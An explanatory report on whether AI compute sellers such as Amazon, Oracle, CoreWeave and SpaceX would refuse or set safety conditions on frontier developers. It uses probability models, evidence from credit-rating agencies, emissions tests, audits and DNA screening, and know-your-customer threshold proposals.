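# Competition among sellers of AI computing power and their willingness to refuse or set conditions on AI developers

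## Who sells computing power to AI developers, and what a seller could refuse

Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that AI developers use to train their models and run them for users. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, need enormous amounts of it, and two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of theirs. Compute sellers are the companies that rent it out, from Amazon to start-ups that own nothing but AI chips. Some researchers and officials have proposed that these sellers act as a check on their biggest customers by finding out who is training what, insisting on safety precautions and, as a last resort, refusing to rent to them. But the contracts are very large, and a seller that refuses one may only hand it to a competitor, so it is unclear whether a seller would turn away a frontier developer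 or hold it to safety conditions.

### What a training run needs, and why developers rent

Training a model ties up many chips for months. The chips work on the model together and exchange results constantly, so they normally sit in one place, on a very fast network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of such a cluster at thousands to tens of thousands of chips, but that range is already too low. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it presented in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, wrote that another 400,000 would come online next (The Next Web, 2026).

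OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train the original GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and the research institute Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs within about nine months.

Few developers can pay for a site of this kind themselves. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. Heim and colleagues say developers often rent because of the upfront cost and because chips are cheaper to run in bulk. The seller then raises the capital and puts up the buildings, but renting is still expensive. OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

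### Which developers rent and which own

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the clearest public figures, estimating how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, meaning each chip is counted as a number of Nvidia H100s based on its peak speed. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Whose chips |
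|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

These are median estimates, and some are imprecise. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its cloud customers.

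For refusal, the last column matters more than the middle one. No outside seller can turn away Google DeepMind, because Google owns the chips, and the same is true of most of what Meta and SpaceXAI do. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover such companies too, and warn that a developer should not escape it by labelling its usage internal. That would take a law, since a company can't be expected to refuse service to itself. Any check that compute sellers might place on AI development could therefore apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller developers that rent, but hardly to Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI.

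Which companies own chips and which rent them can change. Meta has signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave, and Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's chips outright in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX, which took over xAI, now rents out part of its capacity, including to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

### The sellers

The oldest group of sellers is the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their parent companies also build AI models, so each hyperscaler sells to firms it competes with. Oracle is smaller and mainly rents out its AI chips. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Oracle and CoreWeave depend heavily on a few AI customers. SpaceX, a rocket company and frontier AI developer that had chips available to rent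 out, fits none of these groups.

New sellers keep entering the market. In November 2026 TensorWave, a Las Vegas neocloud that runs only chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years, according to Dina (2026), *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*. Five months earlier it had raised $350 million, far less than Amazon spent on New Carlisle.

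The seller is not always obvious. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra, Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI credits compute to the cloud company that provides it. That rule makes sense here too, because the cloud company can usually cut off a customer's access to the machines.

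Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated even as the number of sellers has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for the others: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and a little over 1 million for Oracle. Meta has no cloud business. The four that sell compute held around 60% of the world total, but they use some of it for their own products and laboratories instead of renting it out.

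### How many sellers could host a frontier run

Total holdings do not settle this, because a frontier run needs its chips close together. By late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity between them. These were the five with the most compute:

| Site | Owner | H100 equivalents | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
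| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

The Astra run provides a yardstick for a rough count of capable sellers. A hundred thousand chips of the generation OpenAI used equal about 250,000 H100s, which is also what Abilene held between December 2025 and March 2026. Five companies that rent out compute already had at least one site of that size in the site-by-site data Epoch AI published in June 2026: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and SpaceX. Epoch AI expected CoreWeave to reach that size in Texas by the end of June and Fluidstack in New York by the end of October. That makes five capable sellers, or seven if construction went to plan. The data also include a Malaysian site above that size with no named owner,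 and Epoch AI does not claim to have found every data center.

The count overstates a developer's options, since nearly all of these sites have tenants. If Oracle refused OpenAI, OpenAI could not move into New Carlisle, which Anthropic occupies. It also could not switch immediately to TensorWave, whose first capacity for OpenAI is expected in the first half of 2027. The number of sellers with a large free cluster in any given month is not public and may well be zero. The five developers above were using only perhaps 6 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but most of the rest were busy with other work or scattered over smaller sites.

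The record for the largest site has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If the 400,000 chips Huang mentioned are the same generation as Astra's and are all used in a single run, that run would need the equivalent of about a million H100s. Only two sites in the November list, Colossus 2 and Abilene, are that large.

However, engineers are learning to spread one computing job over several buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network that connects thousands of GPUs across multiple data centers and regions. If this becomes routine for training, sellers with several mid-sized sites could bid for frontier contracts, bringing the number of possible bidders above seven.

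### What a seller can do

Refusal is the most severe of several steps a compute seller could take. Heim and colleagues sort sellers' possible tasks into four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. They describe most of the steps below, which are listed from mild to severe.

1. Ask who the customer is and what the chips are for. Sellers already hold names, payment details and log-in locations. For the few customers who want a frontier-sized cluster they could go further, as banks do with risky clients, and commission reports on who really owns the company.
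2. Require precautions as a condition of service, such as protection against theft of the finished model or safety tests before its release.
3. Report to a government. A seller might do so for every run above a certain size, or only when something looks wrong or an official arrives with a warrant.
4. Limit capacity: hold back part of the chips, slow the customer's access, or switch off one job until the customer has answered questions about it.
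5. Decline a new contract, or decline to extend an old one.
6. Terminate, which means revoking the customer's access altogether.

Terminating a developer's account is a severe step but technically easy, because sellers control their hardware and routinely close accounts. A seller can take chips away from a particular user, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to keep from anyone. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) calls compute "excludable" in this sense. Checking whether a developer has run a required safety test is much harder, because the seller would have to look into the developer's code or data, and sellers design their services so that they do not look. A seller that made testing a condition would mostly be taking the customer's word for it, unless it brought in an outside auditor or the customer agreed to open its systems.

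### Training and hosting

Sellers supply developers with compute for training, which is building a model, and for hosting, which is running a finished model for its users. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to run its products and the other half for research and development, which includes training. For hosting, a developer may rent chips and serve its own users from them, or the seller may offer the model to its cloud customers, as the hyperscalers all do with models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A seller that offers a model to its cloud customers can stop doing so without affecting the other chips it supplies to the developer.

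A seller can generally tell training from hosting without reading anything confidential. A training cluster keeps its chips evenly busy for weeks and exchanges little data with the internet, while a hosting cluster receives users' requests all day. Researchers have trained software to sort AI jobs by type from such signals, in one case with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues caution that the tests used tidy data and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a false report to a regulator. The largest customers' plans are easier to identify, because an order for 100,000 chips on one fast network is a strong sign that the buyer intends to train a model.

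A seller that refuses to supply computing power for training can delay a model's creation, and at most a handful of companies could take its place. If a seller refuses to host an existing model, the developer still has the model and can serve it from several smaller sites, since separate copies answering separate users do not need to share a network. Far more than seven sellers can do that work, so a refusal to host should be easier to get around, though a developer with hundreds of millions of users could still lose a good deal of business while it moved.

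### Choice and legal duty

A seller may take any of the six steps by choice or because the law requires it. It can write conditions on AI development into its terms of service and enforce them itself, but a developer that dislikes them can buy from another seller. A legal duty applies to the seller's competitors too. Compute sellers already have some legal duties, such as detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material. If every seller in a country has to ask the same questions, a developer gains nothing by switching to another one there. It could still go abroad, which is why Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

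A seller acting by choice can usually decline a customer for any reason before it signs a contract. Once it has signed a multi-year contract, it needs grounds for stopping, such as a breach of its acceptable-use policy (the published rules on what customers may not do with the service), or it may owe the customer damages.

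## Why more sellers could mean fewer refusals: the argument and evidence from other industries

A compute seller that is free to turn a developer away may consider whether refusing would stop anything and how much money it would lose. Competition could weaken the case for refusing on both counts, because the developer can take its order and its money to another seller.

### The chance that every seller refuses

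Suppose that k sellers could host a training run and that each would refuse the customer with probability p. The customer goes without only if all of them refuse, and if they decide independently, the chance of that is p^k. The table uses a p of 0.8, which would be very strict for companies whose business is renting out chips.

| Capable sellers (k) | Chance that all refuse | Chance that all of one seller's competitors refuse |
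|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | (no competitors) |
| 3 | 51% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% |
| 7 | 21% | 26% |
| 10 | 11% | 13% |

The rows for five and seven sellers match the rough number of companies that had, or were about to have, a large enough site in mid-2026. With five sellers, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 96% to bring the chance that all of them refuse back up to 80%.

The right-hand column is the one that matters to a seller deciding whether to refuse, because its refusal changes the outcome only if all its competitors refuse too. Otherwise the developer trains its model on someone else's chips. If preventing the run is worth V dollars to a seller and refusing costs it C dollars, a sole seller refuses when V is greater than C. With five sellers, the chance that the other four all refuse is 0.41, so each seller refuses only when 0.41 × V is greater than C. Prevention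 then has to be worth about 2.4 times what refusing costs, and with ten sellers about 7.5 times.

Sellers that expect their competitors to give in have less reason to refuse, which lowers p, the chance that any one seller refuses, and in turn gives the others less reason to refuse. If p falls to 0.5, the chance that four competitors all refuse is 6%, and the fifth seller would have to value prevention at 16 times the cost of refusing. Refusal could collapse in this way even if every seller were worried about the model. It could also hold if each seller is nearly certain that the others will refuse, because each then believes that its own decision determines the outcome, and the number of sellers hardly matters. Sellers might try to reach that position by agreeing on a common policy, but competitors who jointly boycott a customer risk breaking antitrust law.

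This reasoning does not apply to a seller that refuses on principle, because it may not want its own machines to train a dangerous model even if another seller would supply the developer. The calculation also covers only cases where every seller refuses, but a developer that has to move a large order to another seller can lose months even if it eventually gets its chips.

### What a refusal costs

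The cost C depends on more than the size of the contract. For example, a seller might receive $10 billion from a contract and spend $8 billion fulfilling it.

If the seller refuses before ordering any chips, it gives up $2 billion in profit but avoids the $8 billion of costs. If it has already bought the chips and cannot find another tenant, it gives up as much as $10 billion, because it can't recover the $8 billion except for some savings on electricity. But if another buyer is waiting and will pay 95% of the price, refusing costs the seller only $0.5 billion, even after it has bought the chips.

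The site may stand empty between tenants. Suppose the contract runs for five years at $2 billion a year, and the replacement arrives after six months and pays 95% of the original price for the remaining four and a half years. The seller then loses $1.45 billion, nearly three times as much as with an immediate replacement but far less than the $10 billion it would lose with no replacement.

Scarcity can thus let a seller refuse a customer at little cost, even in a market with many sellers. When every large cluster is full and customers are waiting, a seller that turns one away soon fills the space, and that customer has trouble finding another seller with room. Strictly, k should count only the sellers that have a large cluster free. In a glut, sellers must pay for unused capacity, and a developer can choose among them. New sellers add chips, which pushes the market towards a glut. But if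 demand grows faster than supply, the number of sellers can rise for years while refusing a customer still costs a seller little.

The waiting buyer has to be able to use what the seller has, and few customers want 100,000 chips on one network. The seller might have to divide the site among smaller customers at a lower price, or rent it to another frontier developer that raises the same worries. It would also have to pay damages for breaking off a signed contract, unless it has kept a right to take its computers back, as SpaceX did in its lease to Anthropic.

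### Where the simple model goes wrong

Sellers are unlikely to decide independently. They read the same news and hear from the same officials, so evidence that alarms one will probably alarm the others. If they always decided alike, the chance of a shutout would stay at 80% however many sellers there were. With five sellers, the chance would be 33% if they always decided independently, and 56% if they decided alike half the time and independently the other half. But one refusal can make the next one less likely. A developer that four companies have turned away will offer the fifth very good terms. If that lowers the fifth seller's probability of refusing from 80% to 20%, the chance of a shutout drops to 8%.

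Sellers also differ in how willing they are to refuse, and the most lenient one determines whether a developer gets chips. If four companies would certainly refuse and a fifth never would, their average probability of refusing is 0.8, as in the table, yet the developer always gets its chips. This is perhaps the best reason to worry about new entrants, since a single lenient company could supply the developer if it had a large enough site.

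A law requiring every seller in a country to refuse in the same circumstances would deal with both difficulties there, because the sellers would then act like a single seller.

The most doubtful assumption is that p stays the same while k changes. A sole seller may have strong reasons to keep its customer, such as owning part of the developer or depending on it for most of its revenue. Microsoft, for example, was both OpenAI's first big cloud provider and an investor in it. If a sole seller with such a stake would refuse only 10% of the time, five independent sellers would be more likely to all refuse, provided each had more than a 63% chance of refusing. If a sole seller would never refuse, adding competitors cannot make the developer less likely to be refused.

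A market with more sellers might also produce more individual refusals, even though a developer would be less likely to be refused by every seller. If a developer approached five sellers that each refuse 20% of the time, there would be a 67% chance that at least one refused and almost no chance that all of them did. Even a single refusal could alert a government if it became public.

### Firms that check the customers who pay them

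How competition affects p is an empirical question. Economists have studied it in industries where a firm has to judge its own paying customers.

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and the company usually pays for the estimate. Investors want an accurate rating, while the company wants a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. A third agency, Fitch, began to expand with a merger in 1997. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth that year to about a third by 2007.

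In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) examined how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch gained market share, which it did much faster in some industries than in others. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded.

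The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Agencies divide companies into investment grade, the safer class, and speculative grade. In one version of the test, where Fitch's share was low (25th percentile), companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high (75th percentile), they were 2.2 times as likely.

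Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that a reputation for accuracy brings an agency future business, and competition makes that business less valuable. They doubt that companies simply chose whichever agency would rate them highest, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays.

It is harder to be sure that Fitch caused the decline, because Fitch may have gained most in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later shares from its 1995 shares alone. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the problem in the corporate bond market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015).

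Evidence from other kinds of ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance ratings, which became more informative when S&P challenged the only existing agency, A.M. Best. Adding a second checker may therefore have a different effect from adding a third.

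A rating agency sells judgments, which lose their value if investors stop believing them, so it has a commercial reason to be strict. A compute seller has hardly any such reason, since its chips work just as well if it doesn't vet its customers. Competition may therefore have less strictness to erode among compute sellers than among rating agencies.

Compute sellers also have more money at stake with each customer. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% for most ratings, or $425,000 on a $1 billion bond. An agency that annoys one client loses little revenue, whereas a compute seller could lose a customer that fills an entire site. However, an agency can inflate a rating slightly without anyone noticing for years, while a company that rents 100,000 chips to a developer others have publicly refused cannot hide it for long.

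Vehicle emissions tests are a clearer example of customers going elsewhere. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and sets the price of the test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when researchers studied it. Garages cannot compete for test customers on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. They have a reason to do so, because drivers come back for repairs. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

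In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles and controlled for neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this meant that about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

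Several comparisons suggest that garages facing competition became more lenient because they feared losing customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. The effect appeared in older models, where the rules made cheating easier, and almost vanished in newer ones. Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

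New garages reacted most strongly to competition. With no competitor nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower than that of established garages. But each nearby competitor raised a new garage's pass rate by 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established one, so with five competitors nearby, new garages were more lenient. Of the new garages, 40% closed within a year and another 34% closed the year after. A neocloud that needs its first big customer may face similar pressure.

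The luxury-car result matters for compute because a frontier developer cannot easily switch either. A driver can try another garage the same afternoon, but a developer may wait months for another cluster. Its seller therefore has less need to be lenient, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. Compute sellers can also compete on price and delivery dates, which may matter far more to developers than a few questions about safety. But garages have a legal duty to test properly, which the state enforces, while a compute seller can drop a voluntary check without breaking the law or facing an inspector. In 2010 New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

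Competition does not make companies behave worse in general. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes research in which companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only when they faced competitive pressure. Companies under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of competition depends on who the misconduct harms. Customers can punish a company that harms or embarrasses them by buying from a competitor. The New York drivers gained from the cheating, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in where drivers took their cars for testing. Lenient compute sellers would be more like the garages, since the developer gains and any harm from its model falls largely on others.

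### Changing who chooses and pays the checker

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy for unreliable audits. Factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, whom they chose and paid. Auditors competed so hard for this work that they often charged less for a report than it cost to take the measurements. Regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable.

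*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. For two years, those factories had to use an auditor the researchers assigned by lottery. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover the real cost of the work. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

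Under the old arrangement, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a factory met the pollution standard. The new arrangement cut these false reports by 80%. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs the most. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly in the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

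Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes as one package, so they cannot separate the effect of assigning the auditor from that of the fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus. The package changed the auditors' reports by changing what they had to do to earn a living, without reducing the number of auditors in the market.

Someone other than the factory can pay an auditor, because the auditor's only product is the report. No government could copy this arrangement for compute as a whole, because a seller's main product is the compute, and the developer will always pay for that. But a government could separate the checking from the selling by assigning an outside auditor to each large training run and paying the auditor from a common fund. Sellers would then only have to confirm that the auditor had been there and cut off a customer when told to.

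Gujarat's rules included something like this last step. The state could close a factory that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity. The regulator was responsible for that decision, and a factory could not avoid it by finding a more lenient auditor.

### Voluntary screening by gene-synthesis companies

Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order for laboratories, are the closest parallel to a compute seller that refuses by choice. Because some sequences could be misused, many of these companies check both the order and the customer, and may decline the order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first software for voluntary screening to the mid-2000s, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading American companies already meet the standards that a proposed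 law would impose. So companies in a competitive market can keep up voluntary checks for around twenty years.

Not all companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of its research money. Under the framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, laboratories with federal life-science grants were to buy only from companies that screened. On November 5, 2026 the White House replaced this framework with a stricter policy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers to these laboratories will need certification and must screen orders with government-tested tools, verify their customers and report suspicious requests. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding and remain ineligible for up to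 five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover private buyers, so a company that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip safeguards, and a cautious compute seller might make the same complaint. Bills in both houses of Congress could close the gap, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them in February, and it would require gene-synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026).

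NTI reports that major American suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA have endorsed legally binding screening rules for the entire US market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the reasons the issue has gained political momentum. Companies that already screen would benefit commercially from such rules because their competitors would have to bear the same cost. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue for uniform mandatory screening and cite a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Hopkins adds that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep their access to American buyers. For compute, that would work only with foreign sellers that need something from the United States.

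Advocates of DNA screening do not expect every company to take part. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, aims for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. By the p^k argument, 80% seems too low, because a refused customer could keep trying other providers. The post therefore also aims to make it hard for a malicious customer to tell which providers are lenient. If providers also report suspicious orders, each further attempt raises the customer's risk of discovery, so having many sellers to try is no longer purely an advantage for the customer.

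Compute sellers could not rely on that uncertainty. Only a handful of them can host a frontier run, and a developer negotiates with them at length before it signs, so it would soon learn which one was lenient. A DNA supplier also has many customers and loses little revenue by declining a suspicious order, while a compute seller may have built an entire site for the customer it is supposed to refuse. DNA suppliers can also compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences. No such list exists for training runs, so a compute seller would have to base a refusal on a much less certain judgment about what the finished model might be able to do.

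## Proposals to make cloud providers check their AI training customers

Compute sellers have no list of dangerous training runs to check an order against, so the main proposals rely on how many operations the customer's chips will perform. Customers above a set threshold would have to identify themselves and explain what they are doing, while the rest would rent chips as before.

### Know your customer

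*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) models its proposal on banking regulation. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, banks must find out who a client is and who ultimately owns it, and watch for suspicious transactions. The paper proposes that the US Commerce Department impose a similar duty on compute sellers, but only for customers using at least as much computation as it took to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. Officials would revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips.

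The seller would collect the customer's registration papers, the names of its directors and owners, and a short description of the project. It would check these against government lists of restricted companies and report any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include money from an unclear source, close ties to a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than the leading models need, which would make every record-breaking training run at OpenAI high-risk.

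Orders of this size go through a sales team, so the seller knows about these customers before it delivers anything. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

Banking also shows how such rules can fail. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Some customers then split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and an AI developer could try to split a training run in the same way.

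Egan and Heim note that Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in its 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. As OpenAI's supplier, Microsoft would have been among the first companies required to run them. But a law would also have applied to Amazon and Google, so Microsoft's support for one is weak evidence that it would have run strict checks alone.

### Four roles for a seller

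Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024. KYC checks are only one part of the four roles they propose.

Securing means protecting the developer's model and data from theft. Sellers already guard their buildings, update their hardware and keep customers' networks apart. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly not enough to stop state-backed hackers. Developers want this protection themselves, so competition is unlikely to make sellers neglect it.

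Record keeping means storing data on who used which chips and when. If a model later caused harm, investigators could use the records to find out who trained it.

Verifying requires the seller to check what its customers tell it. It might test whether a customer that claims to be running a model for users is instead training one, or compare the amount of computation a developer reported to the government with the amount it used. Spot checks might be enough for less risky customers, much as tax authorities audit only some returns.

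A seller could enforce the rules by withholding chips until a developer proved that it had notified the government, or by pausing a run that went beyond what officials had approved. Heim and colleagues say this would need new legal authority in the United States, with formal rules on who may not have compute and a clear division of work between sellers and regulators. They also encourage sellers to set and enforce their own safety conditions without waiting for a law.

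### What a seller can see

Verification depends on what the seller can observe. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small sellers and interviewed six of them. The table summarises their findings.

| Data | What the seller can learn | Does the seller have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills: type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computation the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly at all |
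| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are probably training a model or serving users | Yes | Partly, by running less efficiently |
| Counters inside the machines | How busy the chips are, and so roughly how many operations they performed | Some sellers do | Partly, by running less efficiently |
| Code and training data | What the model is learning and which tests the developer ran | No | The seller normally has no access |

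A customer's bill sets only an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, because the customer may leave chips idle or use them for many small experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer could therefore rent more than the threshold without training any single model above it. Power and network data help the seller distinguish a large training run from small experiments or idle chips.

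Heim and colleagues think confidential computing might make it possible to check facts that otherwise only the code or data would reveal. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a sealed area that can certify a fact about a job, such as the result of a particular test, without revealing anything else. But in 2024 nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use. A regulator relying on sellers would mostly learn a customer's name and how much computation was involved, and would have to judge the danger some other way.

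### How many chips the threshold catches

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the best-known threshold, 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, with the chips averaging 34% of their peak speed.

That number looks too high. The SXM version of the H100, the usual one in large clusters, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so each chip performs:

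989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this gives about 38,000 chips. The estimate of 60,000 would be right if utilization were only 22%. A seller with 40,000 H100s could host a reportable run if the threshold is 38,000 chips, but not if it is 60,000.

The order also required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. This applied to clusters with fast internal networks and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at the same speed per chip. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could therefore train a reportable model within 90 days while staying below the threshold for reporting clusters.

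By late 2026, the training threshold of 10^26 operations was low for a frontier developer. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra, equal to about 250,000 H100s, would pass it in two weeks at 34% utilization. The whole Abilene site could pass it in less than four days.

### Splitting a run between sellers

A developer could try to avoid the checks by splitting a training run among sellers so that its use stayed below the threshold at each one. Heim and colleagues argue that this would take more than ten sellers, assuming that the government sets the threshold slightly above the computation used to train existing models and that the next generation needs about ten times as much as those models. Ten equal shares would then each be roughly at the threshold.

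The result depends on how many times larger than the threshold the run is. The table assumes equal shares and 90 days of training at 34% utilization. The 90-day run on Astra's chips is an example, since the real run's length is not public.

| Run | Threshold | Sellers needed | H100 equivalents at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations, as in the 2024 argument | 10^26 | 11 | 35,000 |
| 6.5 × 10^26, on Astra's chips | 10^26 | 7 | 36,000 |
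| 2.6 × 10^27, on a million H100 equivalents | 10^26 | 27 | 37,000 |
| 2.6 × 10^27, on a million H100 equivalents | 7 × 10^26 | 4 | 250,000 |

In the second case, seven sellers would be enough, and there are probably that many in the market. Five sellers had a site in mid-2026 that could host the whole run, and CoreWeave and Fluidstack would each need to supply only a seventh of that capacity. Smaller neoclouds could also supply 36,000 H100 equivalents, so even 11 sellers may no longer be hard to find. A run on a million H100 equivalents would need 27 sellers, which still seems too many to find.

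However, that assumes the government leaves the threshold at 10^26. If it raised the threshold to just above the Astra example, the same run would need only four sellers, which the market could supply. So evasion would not take more than ten sellers if the threshold kept up with the frontier and the next model were only four times as large.

Even if the developer found enough sellers, connections between their sites would be much slower than the network inside one site. The developer could instead use one seller at a time, training for just under two weeks and then copying the unfinished model to the next, but it would need a series of large clusters to become free at the right times. Heim and colleagues also recommend that sellers monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. A seller would then notice on the first day that a customer was using 250,000 H100 equivalents, even if the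 customer planned to leave before reaching the threshold.

The p^k argument also reverses when a developer has to use many sellers, because the developer then needs every seller to miss what it is doing. If each of seven sellers independently had a 20% chance of noticing and reporting the run, it would go unreported only 21% of the time.

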